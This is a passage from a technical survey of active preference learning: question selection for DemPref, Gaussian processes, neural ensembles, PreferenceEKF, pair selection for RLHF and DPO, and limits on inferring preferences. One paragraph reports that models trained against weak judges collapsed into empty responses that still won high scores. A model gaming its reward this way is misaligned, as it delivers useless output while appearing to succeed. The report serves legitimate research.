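The conclusion doesn't follow for a series of questions. DemPref picks each question for its own information gain, and the best individual questions may not form the best series. The questions the learner would have chosen without the demonstrations might work better together. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the same paper that greedy selection by information gain has no guarantee, but the proof needs one. Bıyık's thesis repeats the step and describes the questions as "(greedily) optimal".

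A small example shows that the theorem can fail. Suppose passengers want to drive either fast or slowly and in either the left or the right lane, and the four combinations are equally common. Passengers never make mistakes when they answer comparisons. Their demonstrations are less reliable, and match the speed they want 70% of the time and, independently, the lane they want 70% of the time. The car has time for two questions, which it can choose from this list:

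- Fast or slow?
- Left or right?
- For each of the four combinations, a drive with exactly that speed and lane, or a slightly shorter drive at medium speed in the middle lane? Only passengers who want that exact combination prefer it to the shorter drive.

If the car asks its questions first, the question about speed gives 1 bit of information, while a question about a combination of speed and lane gives only 0.81. The car therefore asks about speed and then about the lane, and the two answers identify exactly what the passenger wants.

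Now suppose the passenger first demonstrates a fast drive in the left lane. There is a 49% chance that this is exactly what they want, so asking about that combination splits the possibilities almost evenly. The answer gives nearly 1 bit of information, compared with 0.88 for the speed question, so the car asks about the combination. If the passenger prefers the shorter drive, three combinations remain, and one more question can't always separate them. Overall, the car is left with two possible combinations 30% of the time.

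| Information gained, in bits | Demonstration first | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| From the demonstration | 0.24 | 0 |
| From the first question | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| From the second question | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1.74 | 2.00 |

The theorem does hold for a learner that plans its whole series of questions in advance, allowing for every possible answer. It could still ask the questions it would have asked without the demonstration, so the demonstration can't make it worse off. A greedy learner has no such guarantee, but the harm may be small. In this example, a third question would remove the difference.

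The proof also assumes that demonstrations are passive. If the learner can choose the starting state or the environment for a demonstration, it may do better to ask for some comparisons first and then request a demonstration where it is still uncertain. Bıyık and colleagues say that the best order for several active sources may depend on how informative each one is and how much time or effort it takes.

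They also tested the order in simulation, on four tasks with 100 random reward functions each. The learner had one demonstration and up to 15 comparisons with an "about equal" option. Weight alignment was consistently but only slightly higher when the demonstration came first. Leaving the demonstration out made a much bigger difference, especially in the first few questions. The demonstration was the best trajectory in the question list for the simulated person, so these results may not apply to demonstrations from people who struggle with the controls.

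Jeon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without fixing the order beforehand. At each step, their learner requested whichever type of feedback had the highest expected information gain. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were best early on, when the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons were best later. So starting with demonstrations is a sensible default, and these experiments support it more than the theorem does.

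### A study with people

Palan and colleagues compared DemPref with Bayesian IRL in a study with 15 people and a physical Fetch robot. The robot had to move its gripper to a goal while avoiding an obstacle and staying low. Each participant trained it with both methods, in varying order. For Bayesian IRL, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm with a keyboard. For DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 comparisons, which the robot chose by volume removal. The researchers picked these numbers because, with simulated people, both methods learned the reward about equally well.

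The robot then planned with each learned reward in a setting different from the one used in training, and participants watched the results. They judged that the DemPref robot did the task better and said they would rather use DemPref in future (p = 0.02 for both).

The IRL robot often didn't try to reach the goal. In several cases, IRL had put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. This did little harm in training, but in one test setting the obstacle was closer to the robot, and the learned penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. Palan and colleagues expect that better features and more varied training settings would have helped IRL.

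Many participants found the arm hard to steer, which probably explains much of the result. The two methods should have performed equally well with a simulated person's demonstrations, but the participants' demonstrations were worse, and IRL learned only from demonstrations. The study is therefore good evidence that comparisons can make up for poor demonstrations. It had no condition with comparisons alone, so the evidence that adding a demonstration to comparisons helps comes from the simulations.

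Participants didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), even though it required only one demonstration. The robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or more than 11 minutes for 15 questions, and several people complained about the wait. One participant also found the comparison questions hard to understand.

### When the demonstrations mislead

A bad demonstration is worse than none if the learner treats it as reliable. Suppose a cautious passenger is running late, pays no attention to the gap and drives A three times. With β = 1, the car then assigns a probability of 0.90 to the hurried type and 0.002 to the cautious type. Each time the passenger says they prefer B to A, the answer cancels one demonstration, so the car needs three such answers to return to even odds between the two types.

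Under this belief, "A or B?" has an expected information gain of only 0.06 bits, compared with 0.32 under the original belief. If the car asks only questions with an expected gain of at least 0.2 bits, as in the earlier stopping example, it asks nothing and drives as if the passenger were in a hurry.

Palan and colleagues suggest a partial remedy that they call iterated correction. The learner includes the demonstration in its next question, and the person ranks it alongside two newly generated trajectories. The learner then carries the winner into the following question, so there is always at least one fairly good option. With a poor demonstration, 10 of these questions were equivalent to about 20 ordinary ones in the spacecraft task and far more than 25 in the driving task. With a good demonstration, they were equivalent to about 15 and 20, respectively. But ranking three trajectories takes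 more effort than comparing two, and the method doesn't correct the misleading belief itself.

To correct its belief, the robot has to identify which parts are unreliable. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own rationality coefficient, βᵢ, because a person may control some features carefully and neglect others. The demonstrations depend on βᵢ and the feature's weight, wᵢ, only through their product. If that product is near zero, the person may not care about the feature, or may care but not have attended to it, and the two cases cannot be distinguished from the demonstrations alone.

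The robot can at least find the features in question. If someone carefully keeps a cup upright but isn't thinking about a nearby laptop, the cup's angle will be similar in every demonstration, but its distance from the laptop will vary widely. What counts as wide depends on the feature, so the robot compares the variation with that of simulated demonstrators who either optimise the feature or ignore it. A language model removes features irrelevant to the task. The variation test detects only inconsistent behaviour. The passenger who drove A three times left the same small gap each time, which the robot would take as a sign of careful control.

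In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot then names the neglected feature and asks for more demonstrations that take it into account. In a test with twelve people and a physical robot arm, these extra demonstrations improved the reward of the learned behaviour by about 2% of the possible range. When the robot asked for more demonstrations without an explanation, or only showed what it had learned so far, they made the result slightly worse. The explanation also allowed the researchers to give the named feature more weight when learning from the new demonstrations, which they couldn't justify in the other conditions.

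### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

Asking for more demonstrations makes more work for someone who has already had trouble giving them. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues have the robot ask for comparisons instead. They approximate the belief inferred from the demonstrations with a Gaussian distribution, then edit it feature by feature. The table uses their example of a robot carrying coffee.

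| Type of feature | Example | Starting belief about its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Distance from the laptop | Keeps what the demonstrations showed |
| Neglected | Distance from a person | Flat, so the demonstrations have no influence |
| Irrelevant | Distance from an apple | Concentrated near zero |

To handle irrelevant features, the robot queries a language model ten times about whether a feature matters. The larger the majority against the feature, the more tightly the belief about its weight concentrates around zero.

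The robot still chooses questions by information gain, which now favours trajectories that differ in the neglected features. When it asks the person to focus on one of these features, it assumes that the answer depends on that feature alone.

In simulations with two tabletop tasks, the learner began with 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four relevant features. Across all 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the average gain over the standard method was 13.0% after 5 questions and 11.3% after 10. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after 4 questions in a task where the robot carried a sharp utensil and the demonstrations had neglected both how close it came to a person and whether it pointed at them. Editing only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the benefit seems to come from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected ones.

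In the user study, 12 people answered 10 questions for each of two neglected features under every condition. The edited belief and the explanations improved the learned reward by similar amounts, and combining them worked best. But a simulated demonstrator, not the participants, supplied the demonstrations. The researchers also told participants what the robot should do, such as keeping the mug upright and away from the laptop, and scored the results against those objectives rather than what each person wanted.

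Explanations also made the purpose of the questions clearer and lowered reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. Participants still showed no significant preference for having explanations. Some liked knowing what to look at, while others wanted to balance all the features themselves. The second group's concern has some basis, because focusing on a single feature eventually made the learned reward worse in the simulations.

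To check whether comparisons take less effort than demonstrations, Merker and colleagues compared the workload scores from the conditions with explanations to those from the earlier study, where people had moved the robot's arm by hand.

| Reported workload (0 to 100) | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | Yes |
| Overall | 17.4 | 24.2 | No |
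| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | No |

Comparisons clearly require less physical effort, but there is no good evidence that they require less mental effort. The scores come from two separate groups of 12 people and cover different amounts of work, with 20 answers in one study and six demonstrations in the other.

The method depends on sorting the features correctly. If the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discards good evidence and resets its estimate of that feature's weight to zero. It then behaves worse before the first question and has to ask about something the person has already shown. This happened to the feature for height above the table in some of the coffee simulations. If the robot instead mistakes a neglected feature for a well-taught one, it keeps the misleading evidence, as the standard method does.

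Neither DemPref nor the edited belief can help with a feature that the robot doesn't have. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) tested this with 500 simulated people, who each gave a robot arm one demonstration and answered 10 comparisons. When DemPref had all three features that mattered, it did better than a method that learned the reward with neural networks and no predefined features. When one feature was missing, DemPref got worse with more comparisons, because it interpreted answers about the missing feature as evidence about the other two. By the end, the neural networks had learned the task better than DemPref.

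## Active comparison queries for neural networks and language models

A neural network can avoid the problem of missing features because it learns features from raw observations, such as joint angles, pixels or text. But it makes active learning harder, because the usual rules for choosing questions score each one by comparing reward functions sampled from the learner's belief, and a belief over a network's weights is very hard to sample from.

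When a model has only a few weights, a sampler that proposes small random changes to them soon covers the whole belief. In a large network, most random changes make the predictions worse, so the sampler can take only tiny steps, and at each one it has to run the network on every trajectory the person has judged. The belief also has many peaks, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the predictions unchanged. A layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹ equivalent arrangements. Approximating the belief with a Gaussian distribution avoids this sampling, but a Gaussian over a million weights needs a covariance matrix with a trillion entries.

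Bayesian REX avoids this problem by sampling only the weights of the last layer. Some other methods use no weights, some train several networks, and others track the belief over only a small part of the weight space.

### Gaussian processes

In 2020, Bıyık, Nicolas Huynh and colleagues modeled rewards with a Gaussian process instead of weights. It treats the rewards of any set of trajectories as jointly Gaussian and assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. A common measure of similarity is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the features. In the car example, A = (2, 0) has a similarity of 0.96 to a trajectory at (1.8, 0.2), 0.35 to Mid and 0.02 to B. If the learner raises its estimate of A's reward, it raises its estimate for the nearby trajectory by almost as much, for Mid by about a third as much, and for B hardly at all.

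The reward can therefore have peaks anywhere, which let the learner in the mini-golf study find good targets in the middle of the range. People's answers don't have a Gaussian likelihood, so the learner finds the most probable rewards and fits a Gaussian around them (the Laplace approximation). It then needs only the mean and variance of the difference between two rewards to score a question.

However, the designer still has to supply features for which nearby trajectories have similar rewards. Distances between raw images, for example, are only weakly related to what people want. The time needed for the standard calculation also grows with the cube of the number of trajectories compared, so it becomes slow after thousands of questions.

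### Ensembles that ask where they disagree

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained neural reward models for Atari games and simulated robots. People compared video clips of one to two seconds, and a clip's reward was the sum of the network's predictions for each step. An agent trained on the predicted reward while people continued to judge its latest behaviour. Most tasks took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The simulated robot tasks needed 700 comparisons each, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer a question.

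Christiano and colleagues chose questions by training several networks, each on its own random resample of the answers. The networks' predictions should be similar where the answers leave little doubt and differ elsewhere. The learner drew a large number of clip pairs and asked about those for which the predictions varied most. In some tasks, this made performance worse. The researchers called the rule a crude approximation and said that a learner should ideally choose questions by the expected value of the information they would provide.

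Later results were also mixed. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) found that choosing questions by disagreement helped in some robot tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and made no difference in others. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), disagreement was the best rule on two maze tasks. On the simpler maze, 15 comparisons were enough to nearly match performance with the true reward. *LEMUR* (2026) tested a rule that picks the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed, and found only a modest gain over random selection. The amount of behaviour shown in each question mattered much more than which clips the learner selected.

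Disagreement can be a poor measure of information, which may help explain the mixed results. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, describe a common disagreement method in which each network votes for one clip and the learner picks the pair with the most evenly split vote. Suppose four networks give the first clip probabilities of 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.49. The vote is tied, but the answer would provide only 0.0003 bits, because all four networks predict that the person will choose almost at random. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the vote would be three to one and the answer would provide 0.41 bits. The voting rule picks the first pair, so like volume removal it can favour questions with nearly identical options. Measuring the variance of the probabilities instead of the votes avoids this error.

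### Tracking the belief in a small subspace

Zhou and Biyik propose a method called PreferenceEKF, which makes it practical to use information gain with a neural network. It relies on earlier findings that a network can often solve a task when only a small number of directions in its weight space are free to vary. The method works as follows:

1. Train the network on a few labelled comparisons and save its weights at regular intervals.
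2. Use these snapshots to find the directions in which the weights moved during training. From now on, consider only networks whose weights are θ = θ* + Az, where θ* is the final snapshot, the columns of A are the directions, and z is a short list of numbers.
3. Start with a Gaussian belief over z.
4. Draw values of z from the belief, turn each into a full network, and use these networks to find the question with the highest information gain.
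5. Ask the question, update the belief and return to step 4.

In most of the experiments, z had 200 numbers, so its covariance matrix had 40,000 entries. The standard network had two hidden layers of 64 units. With 17 inputs, it has 5,377 weights, and their full covariance matrix would have 29 million entries.

The update uses an extended Kalman filter. Engineers use Kalman filters to track things like the position of an aircraft from noisy measurements. Here the unknown position is z and each answer is a measurement. Let p be the predicted probability that the person prefers the first trajectory, and let y be 1 if they do and 0 otherwise. The filter approximates the effect of z on p with a straight line of slope H, then updates the mean μ and covariance Σ of the belief:

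K = Σ Hᵀ / (H Σ Hᵀ + V)

new μ = μ + K (y − p)

new Σ = Σ − K H Σ

V is the assumed noise in the answers, which Zhou and Biyik set to 0.07. K determines how far the belief moves for a surprise of a given size. The slope H is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two trajectories' reward gradients, so for a given difference it is largest when the network assigns both answers equal probability.

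Suppose z is a single number with mean 0 and variance 0.07, and the reward gradients differ by 2. If p = 0.5, then H = 0.5 and K = 0.4. When the person picks the first trajectory, the mean moves to 0.2 and the variance falls to 0.056. If the network had instead given the first trajectory a 95% chance of being picked, picking it would move the mean by less than 0.005, and picking the other would move it by about 0.09.

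The surprising answer therefore moves the belief less than half as far as the answer to the toss-up question. An exact Bayesian update would move it about twice as far for the surprising answer as for the toss-up. The two differ because the filter assumes the same noise for every answer. This limits the damage from a careless click on an obvious question, but it also limits how much a correct answer can fix a confident mistake. The method's performance is sensitive to the noise settings.

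### How much the better belief helps

Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of representing uncertainty in 12 simulated tasks, including walking, twirling a pen and navigating mazes. Each method started with eight labelled comparisons and asked for 60 more, and about 5% to 15% of the simulated answers were wrong. They scored each method by how well its reward model predicted new answers, averaged over the course of learning. The table shows how much each method's score improved when it chose questions by information gain instead of at random, and how far PreferenceEKF was ahead of each other method when both used information gain.

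| Method | Source of uncertainty | Gain over random questions | PreferenceEKF's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | Gaussian belief in a subspace | 0.01 (not significant) | – |
| Ensemble | Five separate networks | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | Randomly switching off parts of one network | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.25 |
| Laplace | Gaussian fitted around one trained network | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Last-layer sampling | Samples of the final layer's weights | 0.03 | 0.01 (not significant) |

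PreferenceEKF learned from fewer answers than every method except last-layer sampling, but most of this advantage did not come from choosing better questions. Judging from the averages, PreferenceEKF with random questions was about 0.04 ahead of an ensemble that chose its own questions. Part of the lead came from a better start. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the other methods overfitted the first eight answers, while PreferenceEKF used those answers only to build its subspace. PreferenceEKF also drew 100 networks from its belief while the ensemble had five, but it still did best when every method used five.

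PreferenceEKF's clearest advantage was speed. With active questions, it took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for the Laplace method and 780 for last-layer sampling. The ensemble took about five times as long as PreferenceEKF. After each new answer, PreferenceEKF updates on that answer alone, while the other methods retrain on all the answers so far. When Zhou and Biyik limited every method to the same amount of computation per update, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods failed to learn. Last-layer sampling still learned well but remained slower than PreferenceEKF.

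They also tested whether predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies, which is called calibration. PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling were the best calibrated when predictions from all tasks were pooled. On one walking task with three runs, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error but came second to the active ensemble on the Brier score, which also rewards confident correct predictions.

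The better predictions didn't lead to better behaviour. Policies trained on the different methods' rewards performed about equally well, close to or slightly below policies trained on the true reward. With comparisons from real crowd workers, no method predicted the answers well, and none did better with active questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had conflicting preferences, which a single Gaussian can't represent. They tested how run time grows with network size on networks of up to about two million weights, and they say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of modern language models.

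### What to select when training a language model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people two responses to the same prompt and train a reward model on their choices. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that gives a single score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write this score as a weighted sum, η · φ(x, y), where φ is the network's internal representation of prompt x and response y. If the rest of the network stays fixed, learning the reward is again a logistic regression, but with thousands of features instead of a handful (4,096 for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters).

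A learner can choose the prompts, the responses to compare and the people who compare them. For prompts and responses, it can calculate how much information a comparison provides about the weights:

information = p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ

Here Δφ is the difference between the two representations and p is the probability that the person prefers the first response. Comparisons are informative when the responses differ a lot in their features but the person's choice is hard to predict. One common rule, D-optimal design, looks for the batch of comparisons for which the sum of these matrices has the largest determinant. This favours questions that test different directions in the weight space.

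The choice of annotator matters because some are more reliable than others. If annotator j has rationality coefficient βⱼ, the information is multiplied by βⱼ², and p also depends on βⱼ. If two responses are equally good, an annotator with a coefficient of 2 provides four times as much information as one with a coefficient of 1. But if the rewards differ by 3, the more reliable annotator provides only about a fifth as much, because their answer is almost certain in advance. The best annotator therefore depends on the question. Liu and colleagues describe a method that chooses the question and annotator together and lets each person's reliability vary with the type of prompt.

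### When chosen pairs reduce the number of labels

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods for choosing which pairs of responses to compare. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models each wrote a response. An ensemble of small networks on top of a fixed language model estimated each response's reward and how uncertain that estimate was. The method being tested then picked two responses, and another language model judged which was better. After each batch, the researchers retrained the ensemble on all the labels collected so far.

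They used each set of labelled pairs to train both a new reward model and a chatbot. For the chatbot, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the change in a response's probability during training as its reward:

implicit reward = τ log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is the model it started from, and τ is a constant. DPO adjusts π so that the implicit rewards predict the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model.

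The table shows the improvement over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on average across four chatbot benchmarks and 0.290 on a benchmark for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of less than 0.008 and 0.02, respectively, as noise.

| Rule | Pair selected for each prompt | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses and one of the other three | +0.036 | +0.287 |
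| MaxMin | The best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Responses from a large and a small Qwen model | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | The pair whose comparison is most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that are each likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A reliably good response and its strongest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
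| Double reversed Thompson sampling | A response likely to be the best and one likely to be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

The last two rules are new. Chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs chosen by either rule were better than chatbots trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback rule, or by any of the three rules from earlier work on active learning (InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB). The claim that active selection needs only a sixth of the labels is based on this result. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match a model trained on the full original dataset.

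The successful rules choose pairs for the contrast between the responses, rather than for how informative the label will be. Suppose three responses have estimated rewards of 2, 1.8 and −1, with uncertainties of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. InfoMax compares the first two, because either could be better. DeltaUCB compares the first with the third, even though the ensemble already assigns at least a 90% probability to the first being better. The label provides little information about what people want, but the pair gives the chatbot a clear example of a good response next to a bad one.

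DeltaQwen provides further evidence that contrast matters more than information here. It assumes that the larger model's response is better, so it needs no labels, yet it gave the best average chatbot score. Its lead came mainly from one benchmark, and it did much worse when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with either of two similar training methods. The two new rules remained among the best with both methods. DeltaQwen also produced by far the worst reward model, probably because its pairs always came from the same two models. Reward models seem to benefit more from variety, which would explain why random pairs worked fairly well for them.

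The new rules reduce the number of labels needed but not the computation, since all 30 models still have to respond to every prompt. They show the judge only two responses per prompt, instead of the 30 that MaxMin shows. A language model provided all the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much human effort the rules would save.

### When random pairs do as well

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from active selection over random selection with the same number of labels. They trained models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, in which the model writes responses, a judge labels some pairs of them, and the model trains on those pairs before writing more. The active rule first picked the prompts for which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.

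The main measure was the win rate, or how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's. Oh and colleagues also tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether the models were losing other abilities. The table shows some results for training on harmlessness, averaged over three runs. DeBERTa is a weak reward model, Beaver is a reward model for safety, and Skywork is a strong general one.

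| Judge | Model | Win rate (random / active) | Change in accuracy, in points (random / active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 0.79 / 0.97 | −12.4 / −0.4 |
| DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 / 0.97 | −11.5 / −0.9 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.98 / 0.97 | −5.3 / −2.1 |
| Beaver | Gemma 2B | 0.55 / 0.76 | −9.6 / +0.1 |
| Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.77 / 0.73 | +0.2 / −0.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.86 / 0.79 | +0.1 / +1.2 |
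| GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.85 / 0.66 | +0.5 / +0.7 |

With the stronger judges, active selection gave similar or lower win rates, and each cycle of selecting pairs and training took 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time is hard to justify when a machine supplies the labels cheaply, but it might matter much less if experts had to write or check each label.

The weaker judges sometimes caused a collapse, in which the model learned to produce useless responses that the judge scored highly. In one run with Gemma and Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to none, while the win rate rose above 0.70. Active selection avoided the worst collapses. Oh and colleagues say this benefit was much smaller for the stronger Llama and Qwen models, but Llama's results with DeBERTa show nearly as large a difference as Gemma's. With only three runs per condition, one or two collapses can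 determine the average, so it is hard to say how reliable the protection is.

### Whether the two results conflict

The experiments differ in almost every respect that matters for selection.

| | ActiveUltraFeedback | Random Is Hard to Beat |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the responses | 30 different models | The model in training |
| How the rule estimates quality | A separate reward model with uncertainty | The implicit reward of the model in training |
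| Number of labels | Varied, to see how many are needed | The same for both rules |
| Main measure | Benchmark scores | Win rate according to a judge |

The active rule in the second experiment and the successful rules in the first all look for large differences in quality. Responses from 30 models of different sizes vary widely, so a random pair often misses the largest difference available. But responses from a single model are probably much more alike, so a selection rule would have fewer large differences to find.

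The implicit reward is also a less useful guide. At the start of training, π and π_ref are the same model, so every implicit reward is zero and the rule scores all pairs equally. Later, a large difference means the model has already learned to favour one response. DPO scales each update by the probability the model gave to the opposite of the judge's choice. If the implicit rewards differ by 3 and the judge agrees with the model, the update is only about a tenth as strong as for a pair with equal implicit rewards. A pair with a large difference is therefore valuable mainly when the judge disagrees with the model.

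The two results are therefore compatible. In both, choosing pairs by uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random for training a chatbot. The large savings came from finding strong contrasts among varied responses, an approach Oh and colleagues didn't test. They tried only one active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. They leave open whether larger models would behave differently.

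### A guarantee for getting every comparison right

Choosing response pairs for high contrast is a poor strategy if the reward model must rank any two responses, including close ones. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) formalizes this goal for a fixed list of response pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must correctly predict the preferred response in every pair, using as few labels as possible.

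Common rules such as D-optimal design try to reduce uncertainty about the weights as a whole. For this goal, some of that effort is wasted. Suppose the learner estimates that one pair's reward difference is 2, give or take 1.5, and another's is 0.1, give or take 0.6. The first estimate is less precise, but its sign is already clear, while the second pair could go either way. Zhao and Jun therefore have a simple greedy learner ask about the pair with the largest value of

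remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated reward difference|

This is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. The greedy learner can need far fewer labels. Suppose d pairs each depend on a different weight, and the reward difference is a small number ε for one pair and 1 for the others. A learner that always asks about the least precise estimate spreads its questions almost evenly and needs roughly d/ε² labels. The greedy learner stops asking about the easy pairs early and needs roughly d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

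The general guarantee applies to a more complicated algorithm that plans its questions in rounds and drops pairs once their signs are clear. Apart from start-up costs and logarithmic factors, the number of labels it needs is proportional to

ρ* = min over λ, max over z of [zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z / (z · θ*)²]

Here z is the feature difference for a pair, θ* is the true weight vector, λ is the share of questions that each pair receives, and H(λ) is the resulting information matrix. The numerator measures how imprecise the estimate for a pair is, and the denominator is the square of the pair's true reward difference. The hardest pair is the one with the largest ratio. It determines how many questions are needed, so the best allocation makes that largest ratio as small as possible. Earlier guarantees for this kind of problem covered only the worst case and didn't improve when the actual pairs were easy.

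Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method that meets the goal. When true reward differences are at most 1, the main term of their upper bound is within a constant factor of this lower bound. That factor grows quickly with the maximum difference and is about 30 times larger when the maximum is 5.

The theory assumes that the features are fixed, the true reward is linear, no pair is exactly tied, and the learner can query the same pair repeatedly and get an independent answer each time. Reaching the goal can also take many labels. A pair with a reward difference of 0.01 needs about 10,000 times as many labels as one with a difference of 1, although choosing the wrong response in the first pair would hardly matter.

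In a test on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, the greedy learner trained a linear reward on the fixed representations of a small Gemma model. Over 50 runs, it predicted preferences more accurately than random selection and four other rules. D-optimal design did well early but then levelled off, while asking about the pair with the smallest estimated reward difference started slowly and caught up later. The greedy rule combines these two criteria and did well throughout. Its learned rewards were also better at picking the best of eight responses, as judged by two larger reward models, though some of these differences were too small to be conclusive.

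### Questions that language models write

In all these experiments, the learner chooses from a list of finished responses or trajectories, but a language model can instead write the question. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had a model interview people about subjects such as which articles they like to read. The answers were often more useful for predicting people's later judgements than instructions people wrote themselves, and the interviews took them no more effort.

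A language model used alone doesn't calculate which question would be most informative, so in 2024 Kunal Handa and colleagues paired one with a Bayesian learner. The language model proposes features that might matter, the Bayesian learner uses information gain to choose which trade-off to ask about, and the language model puts that trade-off into words. In their user studies, this combination predicted preferences better than either part alone.

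In 2025, Saaduddin Mahmud, Mason Nakamura and Shlomo Zilberstein presented MAPLE, which also uses what people say about their preferences. A language model helps turn remarks such as "I'd rather avoid motorways" into a belief over reward functions, which the learner then refines with comparisons. The language model also helps select questions that are both informative and easy to answer. In tests that included planning routes on real street maps, MAPLE learned preferences from fewer questions, and people found it easier to answer them correctly.

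## When people do not act or answer as the model assumes

All the methods described so far need an assumption about how people's choices depend on what they want. Most use the Boltzmann-rational model, which treats mistakes as random. But people also depart from this model systematically when they misjudge risks, overlook options or answer a different question from the one the learner assumes. Researchers call this mismatch between the model and people's behavior misspecification. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove it, because the learner misinterprets each new choice in the same way.

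### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we can't drop the assumption about how people behave and instead infer both their preferences and their errors from the data. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Any reward function can explain any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, and such a planner always exists.

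Suppose the passenger in the car example always drives A, the fast trajectory. At least three explanations fit.

| Planner | Weights on speed and gap | What the passenger drives |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best trajectory | (1, 0) | A |
| Picks the worst trajectory | (−1, 0) | A |
| Drives A whatever the reward is | (0, 0) | A |

The passenger may be in a hurry, may hate speed and always choose what they like least, or may not care at all. Demonstrations under different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping, but they don't distinguish these three explanations. On a new road, the first two again predict the same choice, and the third still fits because its planner can include whatever the passenger does there.

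It is tempting to reply that the second and third explanations are contrived and that a learner should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that explain the behaviour can compute the behaviour by running one on the other. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
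2. Given the behaviour, a few lines of code produce a planner that always outputs it, paired with a reward of zero. This empty explanation is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. A realistic explanation also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were, so it is probably more complicated.

The first two steps hold for any reasonable programming language, but the third is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about which choices are irrational. If so, a judgement about someone's mistakes contains information that their behaviour doesn't. But the problem remains even if the conjecture is false. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish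 what a person wants from the opposite.

Choosing questions actively can't distinguish someone who always picks the better option under one reward from someone who always picks the worse option under the reversed reward. Both give the same answer to every comparison, so every question has zero information gain about which description is correct.

Yet people constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as a mistake. The Boltzmann-rational model is a crude assumption of this kind. The result rules out learning preferences without assumptions, but leaves open how well a learner can do with good ones.

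A model may make assumptions about how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who is betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weak. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is strong. She calls in either case, but an observer who knew her calculation could tell which reward she has. If Alice is human, the observer would need to know what her brain activity represents.

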